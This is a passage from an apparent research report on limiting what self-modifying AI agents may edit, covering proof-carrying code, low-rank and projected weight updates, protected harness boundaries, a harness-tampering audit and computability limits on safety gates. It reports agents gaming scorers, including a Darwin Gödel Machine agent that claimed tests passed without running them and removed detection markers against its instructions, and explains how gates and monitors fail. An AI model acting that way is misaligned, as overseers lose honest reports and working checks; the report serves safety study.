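Types can express only some safety conditions, and proof-carrying code handles others. In the scheme Necula describes in *Proof-Carrying Code*, the recipient publishes a safety policy, and the supplier sends a program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The recipient works out from the program what needs proving and checks that the proof establishes it. Checking a proof is simple even though finding one may be hard, so the recipient does not have to trust the supplier or the method that found the proof. If someone tampers with the program in transit, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the policy.

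*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) gives an example from the core of an operating system. A table entry has a tag and a data field, and a user's program may write to the data field only if the tag is not zero. If the program tests the tag before writing, the statement to prove is "if the tag is not zero, writing is allowed", which follows directly from this rule. If it writes without testing, the statement is "writing is allowed", which has no proof. Necula and Lee applied the method to packet filters, small programs that select network messages. Each filter's proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds to check, and the filter then ran without further safety checks. Their software found these proofs automatically, but they considered proof generation one of the most serious obstacles to wider use.

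For a self-modifying agent, this would be a gate that accepts only changes with a proof, as in Scrivens's definition of a sound safety gate. Such a gate can permit more changes than a grammar can. The grammar for the time limit had to exclude unrestricted addition because `add(cap, cap)` exceeds the cap. With proofs, the agent could write `add(half(cap), half(half(cap)))` and show that the result is at most three quarters of `cap`, while the gate would reject `add(cap, cap)` because it has no proof. Every change needs a new proof, whereas the grammar needed only one, and someone still has to state the policy exactly.

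### Which unsafe changes remain

Suppose someone rebuilds the four-settings agent in a language with capture checking. Only the harness can access the log file, and it gives the agent only tools that write a log entry before they act. No change to the agent's code can then delete the log, use a tool without leaving an entry, or keep a permission after it expires. In such a language, an agent cannot express these unauthorised effects if its permissions come from outside the parts of itself that it can edit.

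The types make only some leaks impossible to write. They stop the agent from leaking data that the harness has wrapped as secret, except through timing. A password in a file that nobody marked as secret is an ordinary string, so the agent can send it anywhere it has permission to send strings.

The hint is an ordinary string too, so the agent can still change it to anything. The types limit the consequences, because a model that follows a bad hint still has to act through code that compiles. For example, the hint "Put all commands in one script, run it, then delete it" achieves nothing if the agent has no way to run scripts. But if the agent has a shell, the script runs outside the language, so the types don't stop it. Even without a shell, a hint can lead the agent to misuse its permissions, such as by sending rude replies from an email account it is allowed to use.

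These checks do not restrict changes to the model's weights, because weights are lists of numbers and a type checker accepts any list of the right length.

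## Restricting changes to a model's weights

Neither a grammar nor a type checker can separate safe weights from unsafe ones, so a designer has to limit an update's dimension (how many numbers can vary independently), its location (which parts of the network it may change) or its direction (which combinations of changes it may make). These limits constrain the weights exactly, but it is difficult to connect them to the model's behavior.

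### Low-rank updates

A language model stores most of its weights in large matrices. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, keeps a matrix $W$ fixed and trains two narrow matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds to $W$:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

The number of columns in $B$, which equals the number of rows in $A$, sets the maximum rank of the update. If $W$ is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-one update has 8,192 free parameters, half in $B$ and half in $A$, compared with about 16.8 million in $W$. For an input $x$, the output changes from $Wx$ to $Wx + B(Ax)$. With rank one, $Ax$ is a single number that measures how strongly the input points in one direction, and the update adds $B$ times that number to the output.

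A limit on rank applies to each update separately. Any change to this matrix is the sum of at most 4,096 rank-one updates, so an agent that may add one every night can eventually reach any weights. To make the limit hold over a series of changes, the designer has to fix the permitted space in advance. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses such a space, TinyLoRA, which starts from a few fixed update matrices and trains only how much of each to add.

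With 13 trained numbers of 16 bits each, TinyLoRA can produce at most $2^{208}$ versions of the model, or about 4 × 10⁶². With one trained number it can produce at most 65,536, few enough that a designer could test every one.

### What small updates can achieve

Morris and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with about 7.6 billion weights on school mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, raised its accuracy from 76 to 91 per cent by training just 13 numbers. Supervised training, which imitates worked solutions, reached only 83 per cent with the same number. On the harder MATH-500 problems, reinforcement learning with 13 numbers raised accuracy from 64.6 to 74.6 per cent, while training all the weights raised it to 78.2 per cent.

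So few parameters can hardly store new mathematics. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge and that the update changes its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. They tested only mathematics, and Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models. The choice of parameters also matters. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) found that reinforcement learning failed on base models, which have had no instruction training, when the trained parameters were chosen at random. The results are less surprising with larger adapters. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a rank-32 adapter with under 0.5 per cent as many parameters as the model matched the accuracy of full reinforcement learning on two mathematics benchmarks.

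An agent can also write a small update itself. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 27 billion weights household tasks in a text simulation. About 46 per cent of its replies hit the length limit before it chose an action. Between stretches of work, the agent read its own record and looked inside its network for the cause of these overruns. It found a direction in its internal activity that separated concise replies from those that ran over, and wrote a few lines of code to make a rank-one change to one weight matrix.

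On tasks it had not practised, the edited agent succeeded 45.2 per cent of the time, compared with 41.6 per cent for the unedited one. The edit is much easier to inspect and undo than ordinary training, because it has a stated purpose and the operator can subtract it. But before finding this edit, the agent edited the wrong part of the network and then used the wrong sign. Restricting edits to a rank-one space does not prevent sign errors, because the space also contains the opposite of every update in it.

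Here the agent itself chose rank one. Fan and colleagues let it overwrite nearly every matrix in the network and relied on a gate that compared the edited and unedited agents on 256 reserved tasks. Over four nights, the agent kept one edit. The gate checked whether wasted steps fell and whether task success held up, so it could have missed a change in the agent's behavior outside household tasks.

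### A small space can contain broad misalignment

If changing a few parameters can bring out a model's existing abilities, it may also bring out harmful behaviour. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. In 2025, Edward Turner and colleagues reported that a single rank-one adapter could cause this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

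Rao, Gong and colleagues (*An Emergent Mirage*, 2026) repeated the experiment with 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky and a safe answer. They trained a rank-one adapter on the risky answers and, at regular intervals during training, asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each. A second model scored each reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A reply counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excludes nonsense. The rate of misaligned replies rose sharply as training went on.

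At first, training on 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment permanently, even when training on risky answers resumed. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. They conclude that emergent misalignment is brittle and that earlier work may have overstated its robustness. Brittleness matters less for whether a restriction is sound, because a single misaligned model in the permitted space makes it unsound. A gate could also miss such a model. A standard test of compliance with harmful requests showed no strong sign of the misalignment, because the model had changed mainly in how it answered harmless questions.

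Lower rank can even make matters worse. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 examples of insecure code, with adapters of different ranks throughout the network. They then collected 800 answers to the same kind of harmless questions at each rank:

| Rank | Misaligned, % of all answers | Misaligned, % of coherent prose answers |
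|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 | 15.8 |
| 8 | 7.4 | 10.9 |
| 32 | 5.1 | 6.6 |
| 64 | 1.3 | 3.1 |

The last column is there because the higher-rank models often answered in code, which might have hidden their misalignment. Training all the weights produced misaligned answers only about 0.3 per cent of the time. Drake and Eberstadt think a low-rank update has too little capacity to encode insecure coding as a separate skill. In their view, training instead strengthens a general "misaligned persona" already in the model, because this also makes insecure code more likely.

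Their results show that larger updates can also cause misalignment. When they trained all the weights on bad medical advice, about 22 per cent of answers were misaligned. Low rank did not always cause misalignment either. When models of 7 and 14 billion parameters were trained on insecure code, no more than about 2 per cent of their answers were misaligned at any rank. But Turner's 14-billion-parameter model became misaligned when trained on other data. The danger depends on the combination of model, training data and rank, so a designer cannot predict it from the number of free parameters alone.

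### Restricting the direction

Another approach is to look for directions in the weights connected with safety. Suppose an update changes two weights by (3, 4), and the safety-related direction is the first axis. Projecting the update onto that direction gives (3, 0), and removing that component from the update leaves (0, 4). Researchers have tried both, the first on the assumption that movement along the direction preserves safe behaviour, and the second on the assumption that such movement disturbs it.

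Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, project onto it. For each layer, they subtract the weights of a base model from those of its safety-trained chat version, which gives a matrix $V$. The projection is

$$\hat{C} = V(V^{T}V)^{-1}V^{T}.$$

They then compute the cosine of the angle between each update $\Delta W$ and its projection $\hat{C}\Delta W$. In the example, the cosine for (3, 4) and (3, 0) is 0.6. If the cosine is below a chosen threshold, they replace the update with its projection. A threshold of 0.5 would leave (3, 4) unchanged, while 0.7 would turn it into (3, 0).

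For their main results, Hsu and colleagues use a faster approximation, $C = VV^{T}/\lVert V \rVert_F$, where the denominator measures the size of $V$. $C$ multiplies different directions by different factors. Unless some of those factors are zero, it excludes no update, because someone who knows $V$ can compute an input that $C$ turns into the update they want. Hsu and colleagues warn that attackers may adapt to the method.

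Safe LoRA worked well against ordinary fine-tuning in the paper's tests. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised the success rate of harmful requests from 3.03 to 95.76 per cent, and Safe LoRA brought it back to 3.03. In a more realistic test, which added 1,000 dialogue summaries to the training data, Safe LoRA reduced the success rate from 45.45 to 8.79 per cent, while the score for summaries fell only from 50.66 to 49.79. These rates come from a crude measure, which counts a harmful request as successful if the answer contains no phrase from a list of refusals.

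Later results were less favourable. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) applied the method to models trained on several tasks in turn. For a Llama model, the average rate of harmful answers fell from 38.3 to 20.3 per cent, still well above the 5.8 per cent before fine-tuning, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 11.1 to 43.7 per cent. At the same threshold, a Mistral model gave harmful answers slightly more often with the method (72.4 per cent) than without it (69.6 per cent). A higher threshold helped in a separate run, but the designer would have to find it by testing.

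*CSULoRA* (2026) is a successor that leaves unchanged the part of an update that agrees with the safety-related directions and shrinks the rest instead of deleting it. The paper describes this as a practical correction and "not as a formal guarantee of safe behavior".

### Why the guarantee stays statistical

If the harness uses a true projection to remove every update's component along a fixed direction, it guarantees that no permitted update moves the weights along that direction. But the designer wants to exclude unsafe behaviour, and the only evidence linking that behaviour to the direction comes from samples of the model's answers.

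Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested in five models whether the main directions of earlier safety training are specific to safety. They trained some copies on mathematics and others on harmful answers, then kept only the part of each update that lay along those directions. This preserved more of the mathematical gain than keeping an equal number of random directions did, but it also preserved more of the harm. When they trained on a mixture with 20 per cent harmful data and removed the same directions from the update, harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together. They conclude that any training has a strong effect along these directions, and that the directions are not specific to safety.

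The right direction can also change during training. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, consider training that begins at right angles to the safety-sensitive directions. Let $g$ be the gradient at the start, which training follows downhill, and $H$ the matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. After a short time $t$, the weights have moved by approximately

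$$-t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}Hg.$$

The first term has no component in the sensitive directions, but the second may have one. If it does, movement into those directions grows as $t^2$. The harm grows as the square of that movement, or $t^4$, so doubling the training time multiplies the harm by 16.

This result holds only early in training and only if the curvature pushes the weights towards the sensitive directions. A projection at every step would block movement into the original sensitive directions. But these directions shift as the weights change, so Springer and colleagues argue that the projection would need continual updating. In their experiments, a measure of overlap with the sensitive directions distinguished most of the dangerous datasets from harmless ones when they trained all the weights, but did not clearly do so when they used LoRA.

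Training can also compensate for a restriction. Drake and Eberstadt estimated the direction of the misaligned persona in a model's internal activity and blocked it while training the model on insecure code. After they removed the block, 2.0 per cent of coherent prose answers were misaligned, compared with 5.1 per cent when they had blocked a random direction. When they trained a smaller model on bad medical advice, they instead pushed its activity away from the persona. This raised the rate of misaligned answers from 24.2 to 49.7 per cent, while pushing in random directions did not raise it. They argue that training strengthened the persona to overcome the push, and that the extra strength remained when the push stopped.

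### A frozen model with a menu of instructions

A designer can avoid these problems by not changing the weights. In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) describes an agent with four layers: a frozen language model, a small "steering adapter", a versioned harness and a controller that decides on changes. The adapter is a list of $k$ short instructions with a score for each. Before a task, the agent draws one instruction at random and appends it to the prompt. The probabilities come from the softmax function,

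$$p_i = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_1} + \cdots + e^{\theta_k}},$$

where $\theta_i$ is the score of instruction $i$. With three instructions and equal scores, each has a probability of one third. Raising the first score by about 1.1 changes the probabilities to 60, 20 and 20 per cent. The agent learns by raising the scores of instructions that lead to good results.

In the four-settings agent, this would replace the free-text hint with a fixed list of $k$ instructions. The adapter can only add instructions from this list, however much the scores change, so a designer can read every instruction and test the model with each. The model's response to an instruction is still uncertain.

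The controller accepts changes through anytime-valid tests. An ordinary significance test is valid only when the number of trials is fixed in advance, so an agent that checks its results every round and stops when they look good will accept too many useless changes. An anytime-valid test allows for repeated checking. Suppose a candidate competes with the current version on one task after another, and wins at most half the time if it is no better. A gambler starts with 1 unit and always stakes half the money on the candidate, so a win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. If the candidate is no better, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5 per cent. The controller can therefore accept the candidate as soon as that happens, for example after eight straight wins.

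For each round, the controller issues a certificate that records its decision, the measurements behind the decision, and how much of a fixed error budget the controller has used. The certificate concerns the reward the agent measures, so a harmful change that raises this reward could pass. The agent's changes also affect the data it uses to judge later changes, and Sengupta treats it as an open question whether the established guarantees still hold when this happens.

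With the model GLM 5.2, the full system solved 28 of 52 software-repair tasks and a control version solved 24. With a GPT model, they solved 34 and 29. Each figure comes from a single run. These runs do not test the whole design, because Sengupta left out the gate for harness edits to save time and did not try the planned training of adapter weights. The harness also contains much more that can be edited than the menu does.

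## What current self-improving agents may and may not edit

Most self-improving agents of 2025 and 2026 edit the harness around the model rather than the model's weights. A harness is text and code, so its designer can decide file by file what the agent may change. Douglas Lenat faced the same decision four decades earlier with a program that had no language model.

### Eurisko's protected code

*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a program that looked for new heuristics, or rules of thumb, in fields such as mathematics, chip design and a naval fleet design game. The program's heuristics could write, change and delete other heuristics, and each had a number representing its worth.

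One of Eurisko's new heuristics quickly reached almost the maximum worth of 999, although Lenat could not at first see why. Whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. Such tricks were hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguards Lenat put there. He finally added a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program could not modify.

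Lenat originally made even Eurisko's main control loop editable, hoping the program would improve it, but those edits always caused bugs. Edits usually produced something meaningful when Lenat had divided the code into small labelled slots, each with a known purpose, format and expected running time, and almost never did when the code was a large block. The slots were an edit language in this report's sense, though Lenat introduced them to make the search productive, not safe.

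Eurisko also wrote restrictions for itself. It once replaced an "and" with an "or" in a heuristic's condition, which turned out to be a mistake. It then created several rules that would have prevented this, including one against making that replacement in any heuristic's condition. It applied each rule only with some probability, recorded how the rules performed, and kept two. Such rules can make a search more efficient, but they are useless as a safety restriction because the program that wrote them can also drop them. Another heuristic was to delete every heuristic that the machine had written, and by luck it was one of the first that Eurisko deleted.

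### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement. Nobody can supply such proofs for a coding agent, because the value of a new tool, for example, depends on how a particular model uses it. The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore uses tests instead of proofs.

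The search starts with one simple agent that has a shell and a tool for viewing and overwriting files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favoring those that score well and have few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own Python code to make a new agent. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Python can express any computation, so limiting edits to Python code rules out almost no changes to how the agent works.

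After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs. In a separate run, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The improvements included more precise file editing and a step that makes several attempts at a task and picks the best. They also carried over to tasks and models not used in the search. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot. When Zhang and colleagues gave it a newer model, it solved 59.5 per cent of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0 per cent for the original agent with the same model. Tampering with one benchmark's scores can't be the only source of these gains.

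The agent could not change the model's weights, the archive or how the system chose parents. Zhang and colleagues fixed the last two to save computing time, not for safety, and suggest making them editable in future. For safety, they relied mainly on a sandbox with time limits and restricted network access, and on a record of every change.

A further experiment showed that a fixed scorer gives little protection if the agent can edit what the scorer reads. When its input was very long, the model sometimes imitated a tool call and its result without calling any tool. In one case it reported that six tests had passed, although it had run none. Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 150 rounds with a new score that rewarded agents for avoiding this. The agent's code added special markers to the record whenever the agent used a tool, so if the markers appeared in text the model had written itself,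 the model must have imitated a tool call.

One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by legitimate means. Its lineage had tried methods such as deleting a supposed tool result when no tool had run. Another agent reached the perfect score of 2 after only two changes. It had removed the markers that the check relied on, although its instructions told it to leave them alone. The model could still invent tool calls, but the check could no longer detect them.

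Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking functions from the agent, because agents that could read them gamed the score more often. But the code that wrote the markers was part of the agent's own program, and only an instruction protected it. Sakana AI, which developed the system with university researchers, explains in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the record of changes made the problem easy to spot. People spotted it only after the automatic score had ranked this agent above the one with a partial but real solution. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring a part of the system that can evaluate and halt the rest and that the agent cannot modify.

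### Where newer designs draw the line

HyperAgents, a successor from 2026, instead expands what an agent may edit. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a single editable program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) groups it with Gödel Agent, an earlier system that can also change its own procedure for making changes. Gödel Agent replaces parts of its own code while running and, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), aims to search the entire space of agent designs.

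Other designs of 2026 set an explicit boundary. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, improve the harness of a coding agent. Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *Harmony Harness*, do so too, but reward the security of the agent's code as well as whether it works. Li and colleagues' agent writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language with a program that checks proofs mechanically. The table compares these designs with the Darwin Gödel Machine, Ganesan's Infinity Machine and *PACE*:

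| System | Editable surface | Fixed parts | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | All the agent's Python code | Model, archive, choice of parents, scoring functions | The fixed parts are outside the agent's code |
| Agentic Harness Engineering | Seven kinds of harness file | Run records, tracer, verifier, model settings | The agent has read-only access to the fixed parts |
| Infinity Machine | Prompts, tools, skills, a playbook of lessons, the meta agent's procedure | Scorers, private tests, archive, budget, policy | A kernel that the agent cannot write to checks each change |
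| Harmony Harness | The whole harness, but only certain directories for each kind of edit | The evaluator and the interface it needs | The editing tools revert writes to other directories |
| PACE | Prompt fields and numerical settings through templates, the problem-solving procedure in free Python | The functions that call the model | The editing function rejects forbidden changes |
| Lean proof agents | Workflow, prompts, tools, the logic that adapts them | Lean checker, scoring, rules for choosing problems | A trusted runtime runs the agent's code in separate processes |

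Lin and colleagues let the agent edit seven kinds of file, including the system prompt, the tools, the long-term memory and the middleware, which is code that controls such things as context and recovery from errors. They made the verifier and model settings read-only because an unrestricted agent could switch off the verifier, swap in another model or let the model reason for longer. Changing the model or its reasoning budget might produce a real improvement, but the experiment would no longer measure what the harness contributes. Ten rounds of edits raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, from 69.7 to 77.0 per cent. The search used those same 89 tasks. On SWE-bench, which the search had not used, the rate rose only from 75.2 to 75.6 per cent.

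The agent must also predict which tasks each edit should fix and which it might harm. The next round compares these predictions with the results and reverts edits that did not work. The agent predicted improvements reliably but failed to foresee the damage its edits did. A designer therefore can't rely on the agent's warnings to decide which edits need a closer look.

In Harmony Harness, an edit to the agent's tools may write only to the directories for tools, helper code and configuration. Edits to skills and to control logic are limited to their own directories. In a short call, a model decides whether a change applies generally or only to one benchmark, and ordinary code turns this decision into a list of writable directories. The editing tools enforce the list, so the proposer can't write to other directories even if it ignores its instructions.

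This limits each edit much more than it limits the combined result. One round usually applies several kinds of edit in sequence, so a new version can differ from its parent in its tools, skills and control logic. Over many rounds, edits can change almost the whole harness, but they can never change the evaluator or its interface. Yu and colleagues introduced the directories to keep each repair focused and to separate general improvements from tricks that suit one benchmark.

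The agent may edit the harness's own tests, and Yu and colleagues note that the easiest way to make a failing test pass is to delete it. A fixed check therefore requires the new version to contain every named assertion in the parent's tests. This prevents deletion, but an assertion that remains may no longer test anything useful. The scores that decide which harness is kept come from outside the harness, from functional tests and real attacks that the agent does not see while it works.

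PACE needs more checks because the structural part of its edit language is unrestricted Python. Its editing function blocks changes to the functions that call the model, and blocks code that would interfere with timing or logging. It also compiles each proposal and compares a changed solver with the current one on a small set of tasks. Across four benchmarks and two models, these checks rejected 119 of the agents' 306 proposals, of which 35 did not run and 84 ran but failed the comparison. PACE's agent also has a tool that runs Python and shell commands, so the restrictions hold only if those commands cannot edit the same code.

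Li and colleagues assume that the agent will try to misreport its success. The trusted runtime ignores the agent's verdict and uses a clean copy of Lean to check the agent's proof against the original theorem. It rejects proofs that have gaps or contain commands that could substitute a different theorem. The agent's code runs on a copy of the workspace, and the runtime records any change to the protected files and reverts or rejects it. Within these limits, the share of problems the agent solved on a separate test set rose from 12.7 to 45.1 per cent.

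Proofs are a favourable case because checking one is exact and does not depend on the agent's cooperation. Benchmarks for customer service or software security have no equivalent of Lean. Li and colleagues also had to decide how much influence the agent should have over its own testing. The agent's best version affects which problems come next, because the system replaces problems that all the agents have solved, sometimes with harder ones. But the replacement rules and the supply of problems stay in the runtime.

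### Why the rule, its enforcer and the scorer must be out of reach

An agent that can edit a rule can relax it in one change and do what the rule forbade in the next. The agent in Dispach did this with its list of permitted locations. Neither step breaks a rule that applies at the time. An argument that every permitted change preserves some property fails here, because the first change alters which changes are permitted.

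The program that enforces the rule needs protection too, because an agent that can edit that program can disable the rule. The program therefore has to run where the agent's changes do not apply, such as in a separate process or behind file permissions that the agent cannot alter.

If an agent can edit its own scorer, it can get any change past a gate that accepts high-scoring changes. The search then favours agents that set their own scores over agents that improve at the task. The agent still can't express any new changes, and restrictions on file access still hold, but the gate no longer keeps the permitted changes useful or catches the harmful ones among them.

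The agent must also be unable to change anything the scorer reads, because the score depends on it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's hallucination experiment, the agent could not change the checking functions, but it could remove the markers they looked for. Ganesan's kernel records tool calls itself and scores solutions in a fresh sandbox, so a change to the agent's own logging would not affect the kernel's record. Similarly, a fixed program between the agent and its tools should write the markers in the hallucination experiment.

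Read access to the scorer can matter too. Ganesan's proposers see a public score, but when a task has hidden data, the result that counts comes from private tests that no agent sees. The kernel also holds any genome change that raises the score by more than 0.3 for human review, since a sudden large gain may be a sign of tampering. There is little evidence yet of how well this works on self-modification. The system's only attempt to adopt a playbook it had written for itself failed the gate on cost.

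The main argument against a fixed scorer is that the agent can't correct it if it is wrong. Some tasks also have no established measure of success. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, which Li and colleagues contrast with their own system, lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents for this reason. Ganesan tried a compromise in which an agent writes the scorer before the search begins. The kernel tests the scorer on cases with known answers, and a second agent looks for invalid solutions that the scorer would accept. After that, the proposers can't change it. In one of three runs, the score still favored worse solutions, and the checks didn't detect this.

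Someone also has to maintain the protected part, which the agent cannot edit. Ganesan rewrote the list of search strategies by hand three times, which counts as a change to the kernel under his own rules. He reports that such manual changes were decisive for several results, so the improvement came partly from a person editing the protected part.

A scorer can be inaccurate even if the agent cannot edit it. Ganesan's proposers exploited lenient scorers that they could not change, and Yu and colleagues warn that a search can exploit any acceptance rule that uses feedback only from the training tasks.

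### An audit of released runs

Researchers have begun to measure how often self-improving agents tamper with their harnesses. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) examined the published records of five systems. They define harness tampering as a change that raises measured performance without a real gain in ability, or that breaks an integrity condition. Besides honest scores, these conditions require, for example, that each record match the event it describes, that each result be attributed to the version that produced it, and that no required test be missing.

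The definition looks only at the difference between the code before and after a change. It does not ask whether the agent intended to deceive, or whether the tampering helped the new version. One iteration counts as one unit, however many edits it contains. The tampering rate is the share of iterations with at least one finding:

| System | Iterations with a finding | Average findings per iteration |
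|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 |

Tampering often persisted in the lineage leading to a system's best agent. This matters more than the raw rate of tampering because an inherited change can affect every later comparison, while a discarded one does little harm. The Darwin Gödel Machine had fewer iterations with tampering findings than ADAS or HyperAgents, but it had more findings per affected iteration, almost 1.9 on average.

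A language model, GPT 5.6 Luna, did the auditing. To test it and other auditors, Wang and colleagues inserted known examples of tampering into real changes, and matched each with a harmless edit in the same place that appeared to serve the same purpose. When Luna had to search a whole change, it found 74.9 per cent of the inserted tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3 per cent of the harmless edits. It named the violated condition correctly in only 46.0 per cent of cases. GPT 5.6 Sol found 86.7 per cent of the tampering, but it flagged 9.3 per cent of the harmless edits and cost about 30 times as much.

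These error rates apply to single edits, while the tampering rates apply to whole iterations. If the auditor had an independent 6.3 per cent chance of flagging each harmless edit, it would report tampering in about 18 per cent of iterations consisting of three harmless edits, and about 48 per cent of those consisting of ten. The number of edits per iteration can therefore affect a system's reported tampering rate even when no tampering occurs. Ordinary edits may cause fewer false alarms than this, because Wang and colleagues designed the harmless examples to resemble tampering. The auditor also missed a quarter of the inserted cases, so some iterations without a finding may contain tampering.

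AFlow's low rate is consistent with the idea that a narrower edit language leaves less room for tampering. Yu and colleagues describe AFlow as searching for workflows that combine a fixed set of operations. In ADAS, a meta agent writes the code of new agents, while the Darwin Gödel Machine and HyperAgents rewrite their own programs. An agent that can only combine given operations has fewer ways to interfere with how the system runs and scores it.

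The other systems fit this explanation less well. The meta agent in ADAS is fixed, as Zhang and colleagues point out, while HyperAgents can edit its own. If being able to edit the improvement procedure were the main cause of tampering, HyperAgents should have a higher rate of tampering than ADAS, but its rate is lower. Perhaps the freedom to write arbitrary agent code matters more than the freedom to edit the improver, but five systems are too few to separate the two effects.

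The systems also differ in their tasks, search methods and goals. AFlow might make fewer edits per iteration, which would reduce both real tampering and false alarms. A fair test would use the same model, tasks and scorer, vary only the edit language, and compare findings per edit as well as per iteration.

The narrower search may explain the difference, but AFlow's edit language is sound against tampering only if the true rate of tampering is zero and no permitted change could raise it. The audit can't settle this, because false alarms alone could produce a rate of 18 per cent. It also doesn't show how much a protected boundary helps, because Wang and colleagues did not audit Agentic Harness Engineering, the Infinity Machine, Harmony Harness, PACE or the Lean proof agents.

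## What can be guaranteed over a long series of changes

A gate that accepts one harmful change in a thousand will probably reject all 50 harmful changes in a test, but it will let through about ten if the proposer submits 10,000 harmful ones. A system that keeps modifying itself needs guarantees that hold after any number of changes. Computability theory rules out some of these guarantees for unrestricted programs, but the proofs rely on assumptions that a restricted edit language can make false.

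### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem (1953) applies to any property of a program's input-output behavior that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can examine an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether it has such a property.

For example, suppose a checker could always decide whether a program ever outputs the word "delete". For any program M, someone could write a second program that runs M without showing M's output and then outputs "delete". The second program outputs "delete" exactly when M stops, so the checker could be used to decide whether any program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program.

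Questions about the code itself can be much easier to answer. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the example of whether a program's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can settle by counting. Another question of this kind is whether an edit language has a command for switching off the log.

### A candidate that defeats the gate

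Moser and colleagues prove their theorem about gates with a very simple score. A program scores 1 if, given the input 0, it eventually stops and outputs 1. Otherwise it scores 0. The current agent $p$ outputs 0, so every program that scores 1 is a real improvement. For any gate $V$ that always reaches a decision, there is a candidate $q$ that does the following:

1. It runs $V(p,q)$ to find out whether the gate accepts $q$.
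2. If the gate accepts, it outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects, it outputs 1.

The program $q$ scores 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it, so the gate either accepts a useless change or rejects a real improvement. Every gate is therefore wrong about at least one candidate. The program $q$ has to refer to its own code, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such programs exist.

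Moser and colleagues acknowledge that, for a fixed $p$, this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Their proof adds a specific candidate that is good if rejected and bad if accepted. They use the same trick against other designs, such as a searcher that only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals. The list can consist of a candidate that does the opposite of what the searcher predicts, followed by endless copies of $p$.

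Randomness doesn't help either. If a gate tossed coins and erred at most a third of the time, a program could check every possible sequence of tosses and return the more likely verdict, and that program would be a gate that never erred. Hiding the gate's code stops a proposer from writing $q$, but $q$ still exists, and a proposer can learn to predict the gate from its past decisions. The theorem does not cover a gate that consults a person.

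### Limits on time and on the number of proposals

The guarantees hold again if the gate uses a bounded score and a finite list of proposals. Suppose a program now scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within $T$ steps. The gate runs each proposal for up to $T$ steps and picks the first that beats the current agent. If generating each proposal also has a time limit, this procedure always stops. It picks only changes that raise the bounded score, and it finds one if the list contains any.

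The troublesome candidate fails here because it has to run the gate, which may spend $T$ steps on each proposal. Running the gate therefore takes the candidate more than $T$ steps in total, so it runs out of time and scores 0, and the gate correctly rejects it.

However, the bounded score can rise while the true score falls. In Moser and colleagues' construction, an agent starts by solving every task correctly but too slowly for the time limit. Each update makes it fast on one task and wrong on another. With six tasks, the series looks like this:

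| Version | Right and fast | Right but slow | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

All three updates meet the gate's criterion, so it accepts them, but the number of tasks the agent can solve halves. No program in the series refers to the gate or tries to deceive it. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally testing the agent with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

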